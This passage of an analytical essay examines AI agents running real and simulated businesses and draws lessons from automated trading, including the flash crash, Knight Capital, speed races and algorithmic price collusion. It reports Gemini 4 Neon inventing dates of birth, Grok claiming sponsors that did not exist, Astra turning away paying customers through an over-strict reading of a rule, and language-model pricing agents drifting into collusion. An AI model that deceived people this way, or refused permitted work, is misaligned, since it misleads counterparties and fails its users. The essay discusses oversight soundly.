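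Luna's best-known decision was to dismiss an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it and did nothing for months. Andon's staff eventually told it to search its memory for its policies and consider whether the employee was still a good fit. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at Andon reviewed the decision and carried it out. In July, when another employee opened the shop 91 minutes late, Luna recorded that there was no issue, according to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026).

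Luna makes most of the everyday decisions. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in the agent's own voice, describes Luna dealing with suppliers, prices, orders and work schedules, mostly without asking anyone. Luna consults people, whom it calls the Board, when a tool breaks or it is unsure about strategy. A separate program compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts Andon's staff if Luna breaks a rule. Andon also formally employs the two workers and guarantees their pay even if the shop fails.

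Andon's café in Stockholm, which opened in April 2026 under an agent called Mona, had different problems. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the staff objected, it suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded. It also bought 22.5 kg of tinned tomatoes for fresh sandwiches. The baristas put its strangest purchases on a shelf for customers to see. *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes the first two weeks more favourably, but curiosity about an AI-run café would bring in customers at first, however well it was managed.

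A more lasting difficulty was that many Swedish companies ask customers to identify themselves with BankID, a personal digital identity that an AI agent can't have. Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026) reports that this pushed up the café's costs. For example, Mona signed a three-year electricity contract with a large supplier that would do business with an AI agent, instead of looking for the cheapest one. No simulation had included this problem. A supervised shop is good at revealing such obstacles, but it can't show whether the business would have survived them alone, because the supervisors are there to keep it running.

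Agents have not done better with businesses that have no physical premises. Andon gave four agents $20 each to run online radio stations. AI Directory reports that the agents soon spent the money, and that only the station run by Google's Gemini got a sponsorship, worth $45. Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, claimed its station had sponsors that did not exist.

### Fifteen companies in 77 hours

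Andon's newest test comes closest to testing whether an agent can start a business and keep it going by itself. Andon gave Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon five businesses each, with $1,000 per business. The agents had to think of something to sell, build a website and find customers. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that every business had a bank account, a debit card, email and a way to take payments. The agents could not send unsolicited messages to potential customers, and they had to deliver within 24 hours. The businesses opened on 30 November 2026.

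The results in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* show a loss for every company, from $18 to $503.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Astra came first without selling anything, because it spent the least. It read the 24-hour rule so strictly that it turned away paying customers. An agent that did nothing would have beaten it, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is the best manager.

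Fable's five companies took $698 and lost $1,013, so they spent about $1,711. Every sale came from adverts on Google, and 1.7% of the people who clicked on them bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. If Fable had matched that 4%, and the extra orders had cost nothing to fulfil, the same adverts would have brought in about $1,642 and it would have lost only about $69 in total. So its ideas were not hopeless, and its top products by revenue were both things people buy in a hurry: same-day funeral programmes and reports that builders need for permits.

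The losses leave out the cost of running the models for 77 hours, so the true losses were larger. But a human founder with $1,000 might well lose money in the first three days too, since adverts cost money at once and regular customers take months to find. The result would be much easier to interpret if Andon had also given people the same task. Andon concludes that the models can't yet run a profitable business on their own but are getting close.

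The agents also differed in how they handled forms meant for people. Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business, and it asked for human help 21 times. Fable refused to enter a false date of birth. In this test, Neon needed the least human help and was the most willing to deceive people. It twice made up a date of birth, and it completed tasks that the other two passed to a person.

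### Markets where agents deal with each other

If many companies used agents like these, the agents would increasingly buy from and sell to each other. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) describes a simulated market in which some agents shop for customers and others sell for businesses. Microsoft built it to study many agents searching and trading at once, because most earlier research looked at only one or two agents.

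The best models could find customers nearly the best possible deals, but only when the search tool returned ideal results. They did much worse as the market grew. Sellers also manipulated some models, though Berkowitz notes in a summary of the work that a few, such as Claude Sonnet 4, resisted every method the researchers tried.

All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, which made replying quickly 10 to 30 times as great an advantage as offering better quality. If the delivery firm's agent asks two hundred garages to quote for a repair and accepts the first acceptable quote, it will miss any better ones that arrive later, and garages will compete to reply quickly rather than to repair vans well or cheaply.

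The bias would also make human oversight a greater disadvantage, because a firm whose owners approve each quote could lose to a faster rival even when its own price was lower. That would strengthen Critch's argument about boards that drop their meetings. But the bias also gets buyers worse deals, so their owners have a good reason to fix it, for example by making agents wait an hour and compare all the offers. The models in the study date from 2025, and newer ones may already be less prone to it.

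In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real goods for people. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee's agent had $100 to spend and bargained with the other agents for a week without consulting anyone. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. One agent bought a man a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, but the employees were mostly happy with the results, and 46% said they would pay for such a service.

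Anthropic also ran three other versions of the market that did not lead to real exchanges. In two of them, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and bought it for $2.45 less. The average price was about $20, so the weaker model cost its user 12% or 13% on a typical deal. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike in one version and $65 in another. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no measurable difference.

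The people who lost out did not notice, and they rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what Opus got them and 11 what Haiku got them, a split that could easily be due to chance.

This matters for ownership, because a company with the best agents could gain a little on every deal with people who have cheaper ones. Nobody would have to cheat, and the people losing money would have no reason to complain. The effect may be small in everyday life, since most shops have fixed prices, but it might be larger for rents, salaries, insurance and used cars. The gains would go to whoever owns the stronger agents, and so far those owners are people and their companies.

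### Whose money an agent spends

Consumers can already let agents shop for them. OpenAI's Dots, personal agents that compete with Meta's Muse, can make purchases through accounts that a user connects. The agent owns neither the money nor the goods, and the user can disconnect the account.

Andon's agents look more independent, but the money isn't theirs either. Claudius had to ask a person before buying anything. Luna has its own card, but Andon Market belongs to Vendings and Stuff, a company Andon Labs owns outright, so any profit would go to Andon. The fifteen companies in the newest test had their own bank accounts, but Andon supplied the money, wrote the rules and decided how long the test would last. All these businesses are at the second of the four steps from adviser to ownerless firm, because agents manage them but people can overrule the agents or close the business.

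A cryptocurrency wallet is harder to freeze than a bank account, because anyone with its secret key can move the money without giving a name or date of birth. But whoever controls the computer that an AI agent runs on can normally copy the key, so an agent with its own wallet controls its money only as long as that person chooses not to interfere.

A founder could try to give up this power by storing the key in hardware that nobody can read, but the agent would still need electricity and computing power. A founder who pays for these can stop the agent by no longer paying. To be independent, the agent would have to earn enough to pay its own bills.

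### What a business without helpers would have to pay for

Computing may be the easiest expense for an AI-run business to cover. An average model writes 60 to 100 million tokens, or fragments of words, during a simulated year of Vending-Bench 2. At an assumed price of $25 per million, this would cost $1,500 to $2,500, while GPT-6 Astra made a profit of about $15,000. Reading would add to the cost, because agents constantly reread their notes and messages. A business as profitable as the simulated one could probably still afford it, but the real companies in Andon's December test had no profit to pay for it.

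A business can also buy physical work. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven office vending machines whose agents could ask the company to order goods or restock the machines for a fee. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon's shop and café also use people for physical tasks the agents can't do. An agent's need for physical help would not by itself make it dependent on its makers, as long as the business earned enough to pay for that help.

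Proof of identity is harder to buy honestly. Forming a company would give an agent a legal person to act through, but not a BankID or a date of birth. The business would need a human nominee or an agent willing to lie as Neon did. Governments could strengthen this obstacle by checking such details more carefully, or remove it by creating an official identity for agents, as Arbel and colleagues propose.

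The hardest help to replace would be noticing problems that the agents miss. Claudius didn't ask whether the onion contract was legal, and Luna didn't ask why an employee was still late after months; in both cases, somebody else noticed the problem. A business without supervisors could hire a lawyer or an accountant, but only if its agents recognized the problem in time, and one serious mistake could cost more than years of profit.

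A company with human owners doesn't have to meet this standard. Suppose a shop manager costs $60,000 a year, and an agent can do the job with $5,000 of computing and 200 hours of a person's help at $50 an hour. The agent costs $15,000 and saves the owner $45,000, even though it would soon fail without the person's help. Anthropic makes the same point about Claudius, saying that an AI manager doesn't need to be perfect if it is competitive with people at a lower cost. Agents could therefore take over much of the management of ordinary companies well before any agent could keep a company going without an owner.

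## What automated trading shows

The businesses in Andon's tests are small and new, but programs have traded in financial markets for decades, with far more money at stake. The firms that own the programs compete fiercely and soon drop those that lose money. If competition pushes people out, and if owners stop exercising control and regulators fall behind, these things should have happened first in financial markets.

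### How much of the trading is automated

In the 1990s and early 2000s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most trades. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) note in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* that trading in shares, futures, currencies and government bonds is now almost entirely electronic. A person at a screen can also place an electronic order, so the automated share of trading is smaller than the electronic share. In algorithmic trading, a program sets at least some details of an order, such as its time, price or size. High-frequency trading is a type of algorithmic trading in which profits depend on speeds measured in thousandths or millionths of a second.

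In India, algorithms did about 54% of share trading by value on the National Stock Exchange by the end of February 2025, Business Standard reports. People had done most of it until the financial year 2023–24, although programs had led in futures and options for most of a decade. On India's other large exchange, BSE, the algorithmic share was around 40%, according to Moneycontrol's *Co-location-based HFTs, global trading firms lead to 4x jump*, which adds that few small investors use algorithms. TradingQnA's *NSE Market Pulse June 2026* (2026) attributes a record 43.4% of the National Stock Exchange's share turnover to orders from computers that traders keep at the exchange. Mampatta (2026), in *On the way out?*, reports that the share of turnover handled through systems operated by human dealers, who used to take orders by phone, fell from more than 60% in the 2015 financial year to about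 25% in 2026.

High-frequency trading alone makes up just over half of US share volume, according to WatersTechnology's *Four years of academic study on HFT yields complicated results*. In Europe, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) studied 100 shares in May 2013 and estimated that high-frequency trading made up 24% to 43% of the value traded. The range is wide because ESMA used more than one method to decide what counted as high-frequency trading, according to CMS's *ESMA* (2014).

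These percentages measure how orders reach the market, not who decided to invest. When a pension fund's managers decide to sell a million shares, a program may split the sale into thousands of small orders over the day. Those orders all count as algorithmic, even though people decided to sell. A high-frequency firm's programs make more of the decisions, because they choose what to buy and sell from moment to moment, but people still choose the strategy and how much money to risk.

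Even in trading, machines do not dominate every line of business. The French regulator, the AMF, finds that high-frequency traders predominate while the market is open, but banks do most of the trading in the closing auction. Speed matters less in an auction because all orders execute together at the end.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then recovered in little more than half an hour. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agencies that oversee futures and shares.

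It began with an ordinary decision by people at a mutual fund company. Investors were already nervous, and the company wanted to protect the shares it held against a further fall. At 2:32 p.m. it began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. An E-mini is a futures contract that follows the S&P 500 share index, so a seller gains if shares go down. The company used a program that aimed to sell an amount equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly the contracts ran out.

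*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses records that show which account made each E-mini trade. At first, high-frequency traders and other middlemen bought many of the contracts. But middlemen make money by reselling quickly, and they don't want to hold much for even an hour. Together they never held more than 6,000 contracts, less than a tenth of what the fund meant to sell.

Soon the fast traders began selling too. In the 14 seconds after 2:45:13, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200, according to official findings quoted in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. They were passing the same contracts back and forth among themselves.

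This was dangerous because the fund's program based its sales on trading volume. If 100,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume will try to sell 9,000 in the next. If fast traders then pass contracts around until volume reaches 200,000, the program will try to sell 18,000, even though there are no new buyers. Reselling could therefore make the program sell more even when the market couldn't absorb it.

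By 2:45:28, the buy orders still waiting in the market covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of that morning's number. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard acts when a chain of automatic sales would push the price outside a set range, which was six index points for the E-mini. Traders could place, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades went through. The exchange then restarted trading with an auction, and the price steadied and began to climb.

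The S&P 500 was down 4.35% for the day at 2:40 and 8.58% at about 2:46, according to preliminary figures from the SEC and CFTC (2010). Some shares and funds kept falling after the index began to recover. In twenty minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Hamilton (2010) lists the causes regulators suspected at the time, including "stub quotes", which are offers at absurdly low or high prices that traders post only to have some price on display. These became the best offers left once the serious ones had gone. By 3:08, most prices were back to normal.

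Researchers still disagree about how much the fund's program was to blame. Kirilenko and colleagues report that Nanex, a data company, argues that the program never sent orders that would sell immediately, while the economists Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders were of that kind. Kirilenko and colleagues' main finding is that fast traders bought and sold in the same pattern during the crash as on the three previous days. Their programs need not have malfunctioned, since doing what their owners had built them to do could still combine to produce a crash that no owner wanted.

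That makes the flash crash the closest real event to Critch's production web, in which harm comes from how firms interact rather than from any one of them. But people did not need to understand the crash to stop it. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the full findings to 30 September, almost five months after the crash, but the trading pause took effect within a second because the exchange had decided in advance what would count as an emergency. A company's directors could set limits for their AI agents and let software enforce them, which would slow the company down much less than holding a meeting before every decision.

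This works best when an emergency is easy to define. A program can easily detect a six-point drop in a price, but it is much harder to write a rule that detects when a company has gradually stopped serving its owners.

### How Knight Capital lost $460 million

Knight Capital, a US broker, handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs ran out of control for 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened.

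The program, called SMARS, took customers' orders and split each one into smaller orders that it sent to different exchanges. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg counted the shares it had bought or sold so that it would stop when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight's engineers moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

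In July 2012, Knight added new code for a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors. The new code reused the signal that had once switched on Power Peg. When copying the code to the eight servers that ran SMARS, a technician missed one, and nobody checked.

When the scheme opened on 1 August, the seven updated servers worked properly. On the eighth, the signal started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so kept sending orders long after it had filled the customers' orders. From 212 customer orders, Knight made four million trades in 154 companies' shares. It was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares, and it had sold another $3.15 billion of shares that it did not own and would have to buy back.

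Human monitoring did not help Knight much. Before the market opened, its computers sent staff 97 emails about a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these emails as warnings and staff did not usually read them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring tool did not display the limit, sound an alarm or block further orders, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no instructions on when to disconnect a faulty system.

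The staff suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers that were working, so those servers started running Power Peg too.

Knight lost roughly $10 million a minute, so a supervisor who took half an hour to find the fault would have found it after about $300 million in losses. Knight needed a program that compared the orders leaving SMARS with those coming in and cut the connection if they didn't match, which it could do without diagnosing the fault. The case fits the warning by Catalini and colleagues that human checking doesn't get faster as machines improve, but it also shows that an automatic check can be simple. Unlike Claudius's AI chief executive, such a check needn't share the blind spots of the system it monitors.

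The Knight case also shows that having a rule doesn't guarantee it will work. Since July 2011, the SEC had required brokers to have automatic checks that block mistaken orders and orders beyond the firm's financial limits. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed its systems and concluded that it met the rule, but they hadn't considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In October 2011, the firm had lost nearly $7.5 million when it accidentally traded on test data. It fixed that fault without considering what other programs might do.

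The costs of the failure fell mostly on Knight and its shareholders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of the trading loss, in its first case under the rule. Eleven months after the failure, Knight's parent company combined with another trading firm, GETCO, to form a new company. A firm can therefore lose out to competitors by neglecting supervision as well as by spending too much on it. Knight bore most of the costs of its neglect because it had hundreds of millions of dollars to lose. An autonomous company with $150,000 in the bank could have sent the same orders, if a broker had let it, and left others with nearly all of the loss.

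### The race for speed

High-frequency firms make some of their money by reacting to public news a little sooner than others. Suppose a firm offers to sell a share for £10.00, and a price change in Chicago makes the share worth £10.02. The firm tries to cancel its offer, while rivals try to buy at the old price. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so the first to arrive takes effect, even if it is only a millionth of a second ahead.

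Budish, Cramton and Shim blame this race on the design of the market in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. Somebody profits from each piece of news even if everyone sees it at the same moment. Each firm has to keep buying faster equipment to avoid losing to the others, but if they all become twice as fast, the same firms win as before. Investors bear part of the cost, because a firm offers slightly worse prices to everyone when it risks others trading on its outdated offers before it can change them.

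The race has led firms to spend heavily. A private cable project in 2010 cost $300 million (Romero 2015, *The Need for (Trading) Speed*). Firms have since built microwave links, rented rooftop space near exchanges and put trading programs directly into hardware. Alexander's floating platforms in the Atlantic are close to what firms already do.

Aquilina and colleagues could measure the race because they had unusual data. Ordinary market records show who bought and sold, but leave out the messages that arrived too late. They obtained all the messages that traders exchanged with the London Stock Exchange over nine weeks in 2015, so they could also see who lost the race.

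Aquilina and colleagues counted 537 races a day, about one a minute, in the shares of a typical company among Britain's 100 largest. The winner most often beat the next firm by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4% of races, the winning message arrived slightly later than a losing one because of tiny random delays inside the exchange's computers. Races accounted for 22% of trading volume, and six firms won 82% of the races.

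The average race was worth only about £2. With 537 races a day for each of 100 companies, the total comes to about £107,000 a day, or £27 million over a year of trading. Aquilina and colleagues estimate the total for share markets worldwide at about $5 billion a year. Investors pay for this through a charge of roughly 0.005%, or 50p on a £10,000 trade.

The race supports one part of the case that competition pushes people into doing things nobody wants. A firm that refuses to spend on speed loses money without slowing the race. But the amounts are small compared with what investors gained from automation. Aquilina and colleagues note that trading became clearly cheaper as computers replaced people, mostly between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. Automated trading continued to serve human customers, though it wasted some of the savings.

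The waste also has a known remedy. Cramton and colleagues propose that exchanges collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them at a single price. A lead of 5 millionths of a second would then matter only if the news arrived in the last 5 millionths of a second of the interval, or about once in 20,000 times. The rest of the time, traders would have to compete by offering better prices. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%.

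No government has forced exchanges to switch to frequent batch auctions, and an exchange that sells fast connections has a reason not to. Yet a review of European share trading from 2022 to 2025, published in April 2026, found some movement in this direction (ESMA, 2026). Finance Magnates' *ESMA Reviews EU Equity Trading Shifts as Liquidity Remains Stable* reports that continuous trading on public exchanges declined while frequent batch auctions grew. The consultancy iason adds that these auctions doubled their market share, though it is not yet clear how well they help the market find the right price. Investors could move because they had somewhere else to trade, but people who wanted a slower economy would find it much harder to switch to one.

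### Programs that keep prices high

Two very simple programs can produce a price that no person would have set, as happened with the book on fly genetics that Alexander mentions. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for the book, *The Making of a Fly*. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, to undercut it slightly. The other seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's, perhaps because that seller didn't have the book and planned to buy the cheaper copy if a customer placed an order. Each round of changes raised both prices by about 27%. Starting from $100, the higher price would take 52 rounds to reach its peak of more than $23 million.

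The mistake was harmless because nobody had to buy the book, and one of the sellers soon corrected the price. Programs that settle on a slightly inflated price are more troubling, because customers will pay it without noticing that it is too high.

Suppose two petrol stations each earn $1,000 a day when both charge a high price and $600 when both charge a low one. A station that cuts its price alone earns $1,500 a day until the other responds. If the other takes a week to respond, and a price war then lasts a week, the first station gains $3,500 in the first week and loses $2,800 in the second, so the cut is worthwhile. If software responds within a minute, the gain is about 35 cents and the loss is still $2,800. Fast responses remove the reason to compete on price, even if the owners have no agreement.

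Programs can learn by themselves to keep prices high. Marty and Warin (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe a 2020 experiment by Emilio Calvano and others in which two or more programs set prices repeatedly, each programmed only to raise its own profit. They used Q-learning, in which a program keeps a score for each price in each situation, usually picks the price with the best score, and sometimes tries another at random. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level. If one cut its price, the others cut theirs for a while as punishment, and then they all returned to the high price.

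This kind of learning can take hundreds of thousands of rounds, and at one price change an hour, half a million rounds would take 57 years. But there is some evidence from real markets. Marty and Warin cite research which found that margins rose at German petrol stations that seemed to have adopted pricing software, and that local prices settled higher as more stations used it. Such research can't easily show what the software had learned, because stations that buy it may differ from the rest in other ways.

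In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Itay Goldstein, Winston Dou and Yan Ji run similar experiments with trading programs. Each program receives some information about a share's true value. If they all trade heavily on it, the price quickly moves to that value and their profits vanish. They learn to hold back instead. Sometimes this is because aggressive trading brings punishment, as in Calvano's experiment. In noisier markets, a program that loses money on an aggressive trade through bad luck may never try one again, and because the programs learn in the same way, they all become too cautious. Other investors then trade at less accurate prices, even though the programs were not following a plan.

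Pricing agents built on language models do not need long training. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer found that they quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and that small changes in the wording of their instructions could make a large difference. Chen (2026), in *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox*, quotes Fish and her colleagues calling language models "a completely new kind of economic agent". The cartels in Andon's simulations were cruder, because those agents openly discussed prices with each other.

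Open discussion between competitors matters legally because the Sherman Act, the US law against cartels, forbids agreements to restrict competition. Courts have long allowed rivals to watch each other's prices and follow them upwards, as long as they don't agree to do so. Sethi reports in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox* that courts and scholars have mostly treated pricing software the same way. In 2025, a federal appeals court decided in *Gibson v. Cendyn* that competitors don't make an agreement merely by subscribing to the same price-recommendation service. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision.

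The government has had more success against RealPage, which sells rent-setting software. The Justice Department and several states accused the company of helping landlords keep rents high, and Chen notes that the department agreed to settle its claims in November 2025. The software used data from many competing landlords, so the government could object to more than similar prices.

Sethi thinks existing law could apply much more widely. Judges tolerate ordinary price-following partly because they have no sensible way to forbid it. A court can't order a petrol station to ignore the prices posted across the road, but it could order a firm to stop using a particular pricing program. Experts could check the program's code for rules that reward high prices, or run it in a simulated market to see whether it punishes price cuts. If many landlords use the same program, the court could examine whether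 rents rise with the number of users.

These tests would work best on programs that don't change. A language model's behaviour can change with an update or a few words of instruction, so a program that passes a test might fail it a month later. Chen argues that regulators should focus less on whether software "colludes", a concept made for people, and more on what data it uses and how it works. For example, a rule against pooling competitors' private data applies regardless of how a program behaves.

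Algorithmic pricing is a clearer case of regulators falling behind than the flash crash or Knight, where someone had broken a rule or regulators could write a new one within months. With pricing algorithms, customers may pay more for years while no firm does anything that a court recognizes as wrong. The extra profit goes to the firms' owners, so people with good software can gain at the expense of people without it, as in Anthropic's trading experiment. Machine-run companies could likewise cooperate against the public without sharing a goal or exchanging a message.

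### The rules around the machines

Financial markets have tighter rules for automated decisions than almost any other business. Most of these rules came after a particular disaster or abuse, and most have failed at least once.

In automated trading, a registered firm must answer for every order. Some brokers used to let high-speed traders send unchecked orders to exchanges under the broker's name. The SEC banned this in November 2010 with its market access rule, which Knight later broke. A broker must now control the risks of every order that reaches an exchange in its name, and its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive unknowingly certified only that the firm had "processes" for complying, which did not meet the requirement. The SEC order penalized the firm. A signature is a weak safeguard when the person signing relies on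 others to understand the system, as a nominee director of a machine-run company would.

The same rule requires brokers' software to block an order before it goes out if its price or size looks wrong, if it seems to repeat an earlier one, or if it would take the firm past its financial limits. Because every broker has to run these checks, this is the kind of rule Critch's directors would need. The European Union has similar requirements, but national authorities have enforced them differently. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) describes new ESMA guidance that is meant to make enforcement more consistent and includes a section on the growing use of AI.

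Circuit breakers stop trading when prices move too far. US exchanges introduced them for the whole market after the crash of October 1987. They were not triggered on 6 May 2010 because that required a fall of at least 10% in the Dow Jones index, which was down about 9% at its lowest. Some exchanges slowed trading in individual shares that day while others carried on, and Hamilton lists this mismatch among the suspected causes. Regulators then added pauses for individual shares that apply on every exchange.

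A badly designed circuit breaker can cause the panic it is supposed to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced one that stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. As prices neared the limit, investors hurried to sell while they still could. The rule closed the market early on two of its first four days, and the authorities then suspended it.

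Exchanges can also cancel trades afterwards, as they did after the flash crash for trades at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 level. Somebody who had sold at 59% below that level did not get the shares back. Uncertainty about such decisions can itself do damage, because traders may stop buying in a crash if they fear that the exchange will later cancel their cheapest purchases. Cancellation did not save Knight from its losses.

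These safeguards depend on features that few other businesses have. Every order identifies a firm and passes through an exchange that can refuse it. A program can compare the current price with the price a second earlier. Some mistaken trades can be undone, and another trade may limit the loss from the rest. The delivery firm's agents, by contrast, might sign a ten-year lease on a depot in the wrong town. No exchange can refuse the lease, and there is no recent price that would reveal the mistake. If a cyclist is injured during a delivery, nobody can undo the injury.

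### Trading firms and autonomous companies

Machines do most of the work at an automated trading firm, but unlike an autonomous company, the firm remains under human control in almost every respect.

| | Automated trading firm | Autonomous company |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Programs choose the trades; people choose strategies and limits | AI agents decide everything, including strategy |
| Who owns it? | People, directly or through funds and other companies | People without control, or nobody |
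| Who is liable? | The firm, and the registered broker that sends its orders | The company, usually up to what it owns |
| Who can stop it? | Its managers, its broker, the exchange and regulators | Nobody inside; courts, banks and suppliers of power or computing from outside |
| Where do the profits go? | To the owners, who can demand them | To the owners if the agents or the founding rules allow it; otherwise they stay in the company |

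Trading is good evidence that machines can dominate an industry's operations without coming to own its firms. Machines took over most of the work, and the pressure to be fast was about as strong as it could be, yet people still own the successful firms. Owners didn't have to follow each trade to keep the profits, as Christiano's reply to Critch would predict.

But his claim was never fairly tested, because ownerless programs faced barriers to competing. A program needs a registered broker to reach a stock exchange, the broker must know who its customer is, and somebody has to put up the money. These rules covered a single activity whose results appear within seconds, and they still left gaps that cost investors billions. In most of the economy, an AI agent can already place an order, set a price or sign a lease without passing any comparable check.
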